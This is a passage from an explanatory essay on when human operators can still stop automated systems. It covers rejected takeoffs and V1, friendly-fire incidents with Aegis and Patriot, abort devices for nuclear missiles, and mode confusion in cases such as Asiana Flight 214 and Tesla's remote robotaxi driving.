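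Better engines, tyres and maintenance could explain some or all of that improvement. The decisions hardly changed. Van Es classed 51% of the late stops as wrong before the training aid and 44% afterwards, but the share he couldn't classify rose from 16% to 24%. Excluding the unclassified cases, the share of wrong decisions fell only from 60% to 58%.

### Why crews decide in advance

Crews can work out most of S before the aircraft moves, because it depends on the runway, the weight and the weather. What they can't know beforehand is which fault will occur. Suppose a crew hears a bang at 80 metres per second, and p is the probability that the aircraft can't fly. Ignoring the smaller risks of flying with a fault, stopping is right only if

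p × (harm of a failed take-off) > harm of the overrun

If the overrun would do a tenth as much harm as a failed take-off, p has to exceed 10% to justify stopping. The one-tenth figure is invented, but a burst tyre alone would seldom justify an overrun at 160 km/h. At 30 metres per second, stopping does so little harm that a slight doubt justifies it.

Airline procedures simplify this comparison by dividing the take-off into speed bands. Up to a set speed, usually 80 or 100 knots, many crews reject the take-off for any fault. From there to V1 they stop only for an engine failure or a problem that affects safe handling, and after V1 only if the aircraft is unsafe to fly. Most modern airliners also suppress lesser warnings from around 80 knots until they climb to 1,500 feet, so the crew has fewer reasons to stop when stopping is most dangerous.

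On October 8, 2025, the left engine of a Saab airliner carrying 23 passengers failed during its take-off roll in Australia. The aircraft had not reached V1, and the pilots stopped and taxied off the runway, according to Australian Aviation's *Rex Saab in aborted take-off had engine damage, says ATSB* (2026).

Crews can also decide in advance what to do in doubtful cases. The FAA suggests that a captain might tell the crew before departure that they will continue the takeoff if they are unsure about an engine failure five knots before V1. It also tells pilots not to change their minds once they have begun to stop, because braking and then trying to accelerate again both use up runway.

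### When the aircraft cannot fly

A single fixed speed can't suit every fault. On March 8, 2017, an MD-83 with 116 people aboard was taking off from Ypsilanti, Michigan. While it was parked, gusts around a hangar had jammed its right elevator, a tail surface that helps raise the nose. The standard pre-flight checks could not have detected the damage. Five seconds after V1, the instructor in the other seat called for the captain to lift the nose. The captain pulled back, then harder, but the nose stayed down.

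The captain called for a stop 12 seconds after V1. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, through the airport fence and into a raised road. Everyone escaped, with one minor injury. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, called the decision "quick and appropriate" in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2019).

To stop on the pavement, the captain would have had to brake four seconds sooner. At that point the control column had been back for only three seconds, which was how long the nose had taken to begin responding on the aircraft's previous, normal take-off, so the captain could not have known in time. V1 was still accurate as a limit on stopping distance, since the stop after it did end in an overrun. But once the aircraft had failed to respond to a full pull on the column, p was close to 1, and even a certain overrun was better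 than continuing.

The ground beyond the runway also made stopping less dangerous. Between 2006 and 2009, the airport had added a 1,000-foot safety area, which helped prevent serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion*.

Ypsilanti shows that pilots should not be forbidden from every stop after V1. The FAA's rule has an exception for an aircraft that the pilot has reason to think is unsafe or unable to fly, and van Es judged about a third of the late stops in his sample correct. But the exception also allows mistaken stops. When a tyre burst well into a take-off at Frankfurt, the captain felt a bang and the worst vibration they had ever felt in an aircraft, concluded that it was unsafe to fly, and managed to stop on the runway. Pilots have only seconds to make that judgement, and van Es found that they have trouble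 making it. A rule based on a specific sign, such as a nose that stays down when the column is fully back, would probably be easier to apply, though it couldn't cover every fault.

### What makes a commit point usable

A commit point helps an operator only if it can be computed from information known beforehand and is simple enough to watch for. American rules for some helicopters define a similar point for take-off. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Takeoff decision point (TDP)* (1996) permits no more than two measurements to mark it, such as airspeed and height, and requires the calculation to include the time a pilot needs to recognize an engine failure.

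V1 uses speed alone as a stand-in for the remaining runway, which works as long as the aircraft accelerates as planned. If the aircraft in the example accelerated at 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 2, it would reach 75 metres per second about 350 metres later, and if it began to stop then, it would run off the runway at about 45 metres per second. On August 15, 2026, a Vietnam Airlines Boeing 787 with 287 people aboard lifted off from the grass beyond the end of a Munich runway and damaged its tail. German investigators found that the brakes on the captain's side had come on repeatedly during the take-off run, according to Orient Aviation's *Investigators found brakes activated in Vietnam Airlines Munich incident* (2026). A crew can't tell from airspeed alone that the runway is running out early, but could by checking speed against distance covered.

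The operator must also know when the point arrives. During takeoff, one pilot watches the speed and calls out "V1", and a major American airline has its pilots finish the call by the time the aircraft reaches that speed. The NTSB (1990) asked the FAA to define V1 as the "takeoff commitment speed", a name that would have made its purpose clearer.

V1 doesn't help a crew deciding whether to take off again after landing. On September 6, 2026, a Boeing 767 freighter touched down in Miami at 158 knots, beyond the normal landing zone. The crew tried to take off again, but the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and struck vehicles, killing five people, according to *NTSB reveals Air Boeing 767 crew attempted go-around before over-running Miami runway* (Corry, 2026). The findings are preliminary and don't establish when the crew could still have stopped.

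Finally, the crew needs a practised response. The NTSB found in 1990 that simulator sessions almost always simulated engine failures, although tyre failures led to more high-speed rejected takeoffs. Some sessions also let pilots stop with runway to spare even when they performed poorly, which could teach them that an aircraft stops more easily than it does.

Crews also have to agree on who acts. Roberson and Shontz (1992), in *A Study of Decision Making and Performance in Rejected Takeoffs*, tested 48 pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator with eight situations near V1. Boeing concluded that the captain should both call and carry out the stop. Van Es points out that the first officer did both in only six trials, and that an experienced captain played the first officer. However, an airline's later tests with real first officers made Boeing more confident in the advice. Toshiyuki Inagaki has modelled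 whether the automation should sometimes make the decision instead.

On many airliners, automation can already handle part of a rejected take-off by applying full braking when the pilot closes the throttles above roughly 85 knots. In simulator tests for the training aid, crews with this system armed stopped with more runway left on average, even though most pilots overrode it within a few seconds by braking themselves. They gained the extra distance in the first moments, when the automatic brakes were already at full pressure.

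## Calling off an automated weapon engagement

An air defence engagement runs from a radar's first detection of an object to the moment a weapon reaches it. Computers do much of the work in between, and the people at the consoles may have a minute or less to call it off. Unlike an aircraft crew preparing for takeoff, they can't work out their commit point in advance, because it depends on how far away the target is, how fast it is flying and whether the missile can still receive commands after launch.

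### What a person can stop at each stage

| Stage | What the system does | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks up an object and follows it as a "track" | Check other sensors, or ask who is flying there |
| Classify | Labels the track friendly, hostile or unknown | Question or correct the label |
| Assign | Pairs the track with a launcher | Cancel the pairing |
| Fire | Launches a missile | Withhold approval or veto the shot, depending on the mode |
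| Fly | Guides the missile to the target | Abort the missile, if it has the means |
| Hit | Destroys or misses the target | Stop the next shot and send rescuers |

A wrong label is easy to correct before launch. After launch, correcting it has no effect unless someone also sends the missile a command that it can carry out.

American air defence doctrine has several orders for stopping an engagement, and they differ in what happens to missiles already in the air. After "cease fire" or "cease engagement", crews launch nothing more at the target, but missiles in flight continue towards it. "Hold fire" is the emergency order to stop launching and, if possible, destroy the missiles in flight. Naval crews use "break engage" to drop the engagement of one particular target. An officer who calls "cease fire" to save a friendly jet may therefore fail to stop a missile that has already been launched.

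A crew can abort a missile in flight only if it can receive commands or still depends on its launcher for guidance. Some interceptors home in on radar energy that the launching ship bounces off the target, so the crew can make them miss by switching off the beam. Others carry a receiver and a charge that breaks them apart on command. An artillery shell has no receiver and doesn't rely on its launcher for guidance, so the crew can't abort it after firing. A missile that finds its target with its own seeker may not need a link to the launcher. Omitting the link frees the crew for the next threat and gives an enemy less to jam, but it also leaves the crew unable to abort the missile.

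Even with a good data link to the missile, operators have little time to call it off. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second reaches a jet 20 kilometres away in about 20 seconds. In that time, someone has to notice the mistake, convince whoever has authority to abort, and get the order to the right console.

An abort channel also lets an operator's mistake stop a valid engagement. In a test on June 22, 2017, a data-link controller wrongly identified the target, a ballistic missile, as friendly, causing the SM-3 interceptor to destroy itself, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*. In a war, the same mistake would have let an enemy missile through.

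### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was guarding the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking the ships with drones and missiles. The cruiser's combat system, Aegis, tracks objects and matches them with weapons, but in this case the captain made the decision to fire. Late on December 21 GMT, the crew launched two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier, within about a minute of each other.

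The first jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. Both survived. The second crew saw the explosion and then another launch, and the pilot accelerated to get away. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites as causes a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people who had doubts did not press them. The public version of the investigation is heavily redacted, but Marine Corps Times gives a timeline from it. At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had taken for an enemy missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch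 captain, who watches the fight on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes, by which time both missiles had finished their flights.

The cruiser's crew lacked information that would have identified the jets. Friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded radio challenge through a system called Identification Friend or Foe. The cruiser's equipment for this had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had been down for about three hours that evening. A helicopter landing on the cruiser had forced the crew to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the shots.

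Observers aboard the cruiser also wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". The cruiser had taken no part in planning the air strikes from which the group's jets were returning, and a new shift was taking over in its combat information center, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

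Other people had at least some of the missing facts. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote an account in early 2025 based on informants he did not name. According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, one operator on the cruiser had received a friendly reply from the jet before the radar coverage was cut. Another recognized the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier announced over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act.

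Eyer's details are second-hand, but the investigators reached a similar conclusion. They found that people on watch across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard.

The Navy calls the arrangement between the admiral and the cruiser "command by negation", a form of management by exception in which the captain could fire unless a superior objected. The investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

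The shootdown provides almost no evidence of how well in-flight aborts work, because nobody seems to have ordered one. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the second missile "deactivated before impact", but the aircrew described a near miss by a missile whose motor had burned out, and in no account did the cruiser abort it. The carrier's first sign of trouble came in the same minute as the first launch, so aborting that missile would have required a decision within seconds. Stopping the second would have required only a spoken order before launch. The group already had a reason to give that order because the first jet had been destroyed, although it is unclear whether the radio plea came before or after the second launch.

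The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and found that the identification problem affected other ships. Those repairs should make a wrong label less likely, but they would not have made the battle watch captain speak sooner.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led a study of what went wrong.

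*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot missile system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort the missile in flight. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, which was built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there would be hardly any friendly traffic. Patriot, by contrast, works in crowded skies, and its automatic mode gives operators few opportunities to influence what it does.

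Almost everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose a system labels all nine missiles correctly and mistakes one flight in a thousand for an enemy. It would produce 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82% of its "hostile" labels would be wrong. The real error rate was evidently far lower, but operators told only that such a system is 99.9% accurate would badly misjudge how much to trust an alarm.

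Patriot's software classified the Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, whom the Army had trained to trust the software, had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The UK Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the classification criteria were too loose for the threat Iraq posed.

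After that shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so they could not fire. Some days later, Patriot's software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of radar interference. An officer at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile, found an F-18 instead and hit it.

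An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to terminate the engagement after launch. It held that the evidence available at the time would have justified an abort. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. Their screens showed a ballistic missile, which they had trained to shoot at, so they saw no reason to use the abort channel, even though it worked.

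Hawley concludes that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. He reports that officials would consider the requirement for human control met with little more than "a warm body" at the console. General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. People monitor poorly under those conditions, and an operator who has stopped following events needs time to catch up before making an informed decision to veto an engagement.

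The official remedies all gave people more control. An Army briefing of July 2003 advised crews to operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control, but noted that heavy missile attacks would need the largely automatic design. The Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before such permission could. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

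### Destroying a nuclear missile after launch

A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, far longer than an air defence missile. American test missiles carry a device that lets safety officers destroy them if they stray off course, but the missiles on alert do not. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed adding one, so that a government could destroy a missile launched by accident or without authority.

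Locks and codes make an unauthorized launch less likely, but they cannot stop a missile after launch. Destroying it in flight might scatter debris and radioactive material, whereas letting it continue could destroy a city and start a war. Aborting therefore remains the better choice for as long as it is possible, so the commit point depends only on when the equipment can no longer destroy the missile.

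The chance to abort a launched missile may end early. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes, after which it releases its warheads. From then on, a charge attached to the rocket can't stop them, and an abort would need a receiver on every warhead. Officials would have only minutes to detect the launch, establish that nobody had authorized it and send the command.

Opponents fear that an enemy could use the device. A country that stole the codes could destroy retaliatory missiles as they rose, and even the suspicion of a theft could weaken deterrence. A government unsure that its missiles would arrive might build more of them or feel pressure to fire sooner. Strong encryption with a separate code for each missile reduces this danger, because one stolen code would expose only one missile. But a command centre that must act within minutes needs all the codes readily available, so an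 intruder could steal them all at once.

Engineers could also design the system so that a properly authorized launch turns off the abort receiver. An enemy could then not use the receiver to stop a real retaliation. However, the government could no longer call off an authorized launch ordered on a false warning, and anyone able to forge the authorization could also disable the abort.

The device is worth having if

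(chance of a launch it would stop) × (harm prevented) > (chance an enemy exploits it) × (harm caused)

Both chances are presumably tiny, and nobody has the data to estimate either. Testing the security of the codes gives supporters a way to answer part of the objection, but they can't prove that a rival will believe the answer.

### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023. It requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive also defines "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable.

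The directive sets no minimum time for a veto and does not require every missile to have an abort link. Supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment are exempt from the senior review that many other autonomous weapons need. Patriot was doing this kind of work in 2003. The rule on exceeding limits would not have helped the F-18, because the aircraft was mislabeled but the engagement took place where and when the crew's commanders expected one.

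More generally, the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In Americans for Responsible Innovation's essay *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik objects that an operator could meet this standard by merely glancing at a recommendation. International law is no more specific. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule for when a person must be able to stop an engagement.

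### Whether a mandatory delay helps

Viteznik proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the shot. The rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles and other platforms. It would exempt defences against incoming munitions, such as systems that shoot down rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds. Commanders could waive the rule.

The number comes partly from studies of drivers taking over from automation. Drivers with less than about three seconds understand very little of the situation, and their understanding improves up to about seven seconds. Other research found that identification suffers when position reports are around ten seconds old. Neither is a close match for calling off an engagement. A driver who looks up sees the road, but an air defence operator sees a screen, and looking at a wrong label for five more seconds may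 only make it more familiar.

The essay also cites the Tornado, saying the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry's figure of about one minute for the decision alone is better evidence, since the inquiry investigated the shootdown itself. That figure also changes the lesson, because it means the crew had time to wait. Waiting would probably have worked, since new information was coming. Five seconds might not have been long enough for the flight path to change, and Viteznik accepts that the case doesn't prove otherwise.

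The effect of a delay depends on the threat. Suppose a cruise missile is 25 kilometres from a ship and approaching at 250 metres per second, and the crew can engage it with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second. If they fire at once, the two meet 20 kilometres from the ship. If they wait five seconds, the two meet at 19 kilometres. Against a missile flying three times as fast, the same wait moves the meeting point from about 14 kilometres to about 12. The crew can still fire in both cases, but has less room for a second shot if the first misses.

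The delay grows quickly if one person has to review several threats in turn. Reviewing twenty of the slower missiles at five seconds each would take 100 seconds, long enough for them to travel the whole 25 kilometres. Although Hawley criticises Patriot, he accepts that defending against a saturation attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who try to review everything will be overwhelmed.

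The 2003 figures allow a rough comparison. Patriot crews engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft. If a delay would prevent a share *q* of mistaken engagements and lose a share *l* of real ones, it does more good than harm when

2 × *q* × (harm of a mistake) > 9 × *l* × (harm of a missed missile)

If missing a missile does as much harm as losing a jet, and the delay prevents half the mistakes, the delay is worthwhile as long as it loses fewer than one real engagement in nine. If a missed missile does five times as much harm, which it easily could if it hits a crowded base, the limit falls to one in 45.

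Mistakes can also be far worse than the loss of a jet. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence operators, examines the Patriot cases alongside the shootdowns of three airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020, which killed 764 people in total. A mistake could also lead to retaliation against the wrong party. *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz Due To Friendly Fire* (Lee, 2026) reports that when a US F-16 went down there on December 4, 2026, American officials first suspected an Iranian missile. It took them two days to attribute the loss to another US aircraft, and the military is still investigating.

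A delay prevents mistakes only if somebody uses it to check the target or if new information arrives. The Tornado crew would probably have benefited from a delay. On the Gettysburg, people who knew or suspected the truth failed to get through to the captain, and a few more seconds would have helped only if one of them had spoken up more forcefully. A rule that made the captain ask the carrier whether any friendly aircraft were still in the air would have made better use of those seconds. The rule would suit a night with two unknown tracks but would have to be suspended in an attack by twenty missiles, so commanders would need to decide beforehand how many threats should suspend it.

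## Taking control without knowing what the machine is doing

An override can arrive in time and still fail because the person giving it has misjudged what the machine is doing. *Mode confusion* is a false belief about which mode the automation is in or what that mode does. An *automation surprise* occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Mode confusion often leads to a surprise, and the operator notices nothing odd until it does. Surprises can also have other causes, such as a faulty sensor.

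Mode confusion undermines an override when a person gives a command that suits one mode while the machine is in another. Riders do this when they keep pressing stop on a runaway escalator whose motor is already off.

Startle and loss of skill can also spoil an override, but they need different remedies from a poor understanding of the automation. Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something sudden, such as a bang, and it can disrupt even a pilot who understands the automation. A pilot who has lost skill knows what to do but is too out of practice to do it well. Practising hand flying can restore that skill, but it won't teach a pilot what an autopilot mode does.

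In their 1997 review *Automation Surprises*, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings traced such surprises to miscommunication between crews and automation, which leaves a gap between what pilots expect the system to do and what it does.

### Tests in a flight simulator

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots on a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers changed the instructions, introduced failures and asked the pilot what the automation would do next.

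In one question, the researchers asked each pilot how they would reject a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on, which moves the thrust levers by motor. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers towards take-off thrust, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. At 64 knots and above, the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. This would have worked at 70 knots, but at 40 knots the engines would have powered up again. When the researchers asked directly about disconnecting, three of the pilots realized their mistake. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand in case they moved.

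Many pilots also didn't know how to override an automatic approach. Once the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway, the researchers asked the pilots how they would leave approach mode if a controller ordered a turn to avoid traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven gave at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode.

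Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. Ordinary flights seldom expose the gaps in pilots' knowledge, which may be why those gaps had persisted. Some pilots could also recite how the automation worked but failed to apply that knowledge when they needed it, a problem that Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge.

The sample was small, and the pilots described the procedure instead of carrying it out, so the study doesn't show that 80% of pilots would mishandle a real rejected take-off at low speed. Sarter and Woods later ran a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, which had more advanced automation, and reported in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* that mode errors and surprises still occurred.

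### How often automation surprises pilots

Simulator studies deliberately put pilots in rare situations, so they can't show how often surprises occur in service. *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) estimated this from a survey of a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots. The pilots averaged about three surprises a year each. Fewer than 10% of the cases the researchers reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or altitude.

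At those rates, an airline with 1,000 pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year and up to 300 undesired states, although two pilots on the same flight may both count the same event. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours. The survey probably misses some mode confusion, because crews can't report mode changes they never noticed.

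Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, examined 234 automation surprises that American airline crews had reported to a safety database in 2012. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. In 63% of the cases where an aircraft strayed off course, air traffic controllers noticed before the pilots did.

Crews recovered by switching to manual control in 90 of the 200 cases with enough detail to tell, and kept using some automation in the other 110. Redirecting the automation may therefore be enough to correct a surprise. The figures don't show which method is safer, though, because crews presumably chose the one that suited the problem.

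Researchers disagree about how much pilots are to blame. Trippe and Mauro found that pilots' actions set off two thirds of the surprises that had an identifiable trigger. More than half of those actions were attempts to follow a controller's instructions. De Boer and Hurts attribute surprises to complex systems and interfaces. *Models of Automation surprise*, another analysis of field data, supports an explanation based on how people and machines make sense of a situation together over one based on the individual pilot's thinking. These findings are compatible, since a confusing interface can cause a pilot to press the wrong button.

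### Asiana Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people aboard. The captain flying was new to the 777, the other pilot was on a first trip as an instructor, and a relief first officer was observing. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent without it. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high.

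NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains why the aircraft began to climb when the trainee tried to descend faster. The trainee had set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet, ready for a climb if the crew had to abandon the landing. The trainee then selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the target altitude. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so it climbed.

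The trainee stopped the climb by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. This also put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which its motors have no power and it doesn't control airspeed. The trainee believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling speed once the levers were released, and would add thrust if the aircraft became too slow, but it does neither in HOLD. If the autothrottle had been in its speed mode, the same pull would have had no lasting effect.

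Albright (2020), in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reproduces the investigators' timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 84 | The trainee selects flight level change, and the thrust levers start to move forward |
| 81 | The trainee disconnects the autopilot |
| 77 | The levers reach idle, and the autothrottle changes to HOLD |
| 35 | The aircraft descends through 500 feet at 137 knots, its target speed |
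| 18 | At about 200 feet and 120 knots, the instructor notices the low speed |
| 11 | A caution alert sounds at 124 feet and 114 knots |
| 7 | The instructor pushes the levers forward |
| 0 | The aircraft hits a seawall at 106 knots |

At 500 feet the aircraft was at its target speed, but only for a moment, because it was still slowing down. The engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast, so under Asiana's rules the crew should have abandoned the landing. In practice, industry statistics indicate that crews continue to a landing in about 97% of unstable approaches.

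The crew could probably have avoided the seawall by adding full thrust 11 seconds before impact. The instructor added it about four seconds later, too late for the engines to build up enough thrust. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured.

The word HOLD had appeared on both pilots' displays, inside a green box that lasted ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. An investigator quoted in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) said the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed, and the trainee at least 24. Research has repeatedly found that busy people check a reading less often when they think automation is controlling it.

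An informal Asiana procedure nearly restored the speed control by accident. Before a visual landing, crews would turn off both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turn one back on. With the autopilot disconnected, turning both off would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode. NTSB's *Operational Factors* notes that the two were never off at the same time on this flight, and that the 777's manuals did not mention the effect.

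The trainee's override succeeded, but it lasted longer than the trainee realized. The automation did not resist the override, whereas the autopilot on China Airlines Flight 140 resisted the pilot before the 1994 crash.

Other pilots shared the misunderstanding. One Asiana instructor told investigators that the levers would advance again after the pilot released them, and another didn't know what mode the autothrottle would be in. Two others answered correctly. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana crews since 2006 learned only in 2012 that HOLD does not protect against low speed. FlightGlobal reports similar confusion among other 777 and 787 pilots. Yet a ground instructor had warned a class that included the trainee about this exception, so the trainee may have known about it but failed to apply it when needed, a problem called inert knowledge.

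The NTSB said the probable causes included the crew's handling of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to climb away. It said the contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and poor explanations of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it in HOLD. Regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem, according to KQED.

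Mode confusion explains only part of the accident. The airspeed was displayed throughout, and a crew that watched it could have added thrust without knowing what HOLD meant. A loss or lack of skill also contributed. The trainee never adjusted the trim, which relieves the force a pilot has to apply to the control column. Because the trainee was already pulling hard, the extra force needed as the aircraft slowed was less noticeable. The NTSB thought more practice at flying the 777 by hand would probably have helped the trainee notice the falling speed and add power.

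### Steering and braking after a takeover

Drivers can also take control quickly but respond badly. In *Take over!*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator five or seven seconds' warning before they had to take over. Those with less time decided sooner but generally responded worse, so a short takeover time may reflect haste more than readiness.

Drivers take longer to regain steady steering than to make their first response. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their lane position after the automation switched off. That is more than ten times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' pooled experiments. A little weaving may be harmless on an empty road, but a driver who takes over to avoid an obstacle needs to steer accurately at once.

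A driver who takes over may steer poorly if the car responds differently from when they last held the wheel. In *Motor learning affects car-to-driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell and colleagues (2016) had drivers on a test track take over after the car's speed or steering response had changed. The drivers steered differently from normal while they adapted. The same turn of the wheel moves a car sideways much faster at high speed, so a turn that was right a few minutes earlier can be too large once the car has sped up.

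Drivers can also confuse their car's modes. In some cars, pressing the brake turns off the automatic speed control but leaves the steering assistance on, while in others it turns off both. A driver who expects the steering assistance to stay on may brake correctly and then drift out of the lane.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving one of its robotaxis. In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor aboard asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

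In January 2026 another safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and scraped a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour, according to Tesla's federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026). Neither Austin car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In May 2026 a car in Houston went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour while an operator was trying to get it out of a dead-end road.

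All three cars needed help because they were stuck, so these were handovers rather than overrides. The operators did not have to take control quickly, so network delay can't have made the takeovers late, though it may have made their steering less accurate afterwards. The published accounts don't establish whether the operators misunderstood what the car was doing, couldn't see enough or misjudged the space. Tesla described the stump in Houston as hidden.

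Three crashes also can't show how risky remote driving is, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff do it. Three crashes in 300 remote drives would be a rate of 1%, while three in 30,000 would be 0.01%. Successful interventions never appear in crash reports, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often remote driving fails. Remote operators may also drive in awkward places more often than the cars do, because those are where cars get stuck.

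Even the number of crashes is hard to establish from the federal data. The January report lists the driver or operator type as "None" and the automation as engaged, although its narrative describes a remote operator taking over. Tesla first entered a remote operator in the operator-type field in the Houston report. A search of that field alone would have found only one of the three crashes.

The cases show that a person can take over a stationary car when there is no emergency and still crash it. They are also consistent with low speeds limiting harm, since the January and Houston crashes damaged only property.

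Waymo's remote staff only advise its cars, except that specially trained staff can prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used this function outside training, so there is no record to compare with Tesla's.

### Showing the operator more information

Some research supports clearer displays as a remedy for mode confusion. When Sarter and Woods simulated the loss of the radio beam that guides the descent, the only sign on the pilots' main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots who were looking straight at it took several minutes to notice. Trippe and Mauro recommend displays that predict the aircraft's path, because many crews in their sample discovered a programming error only once the aircraft had strayed. They based the recommendation on pilots' reports and did not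 test such a display.

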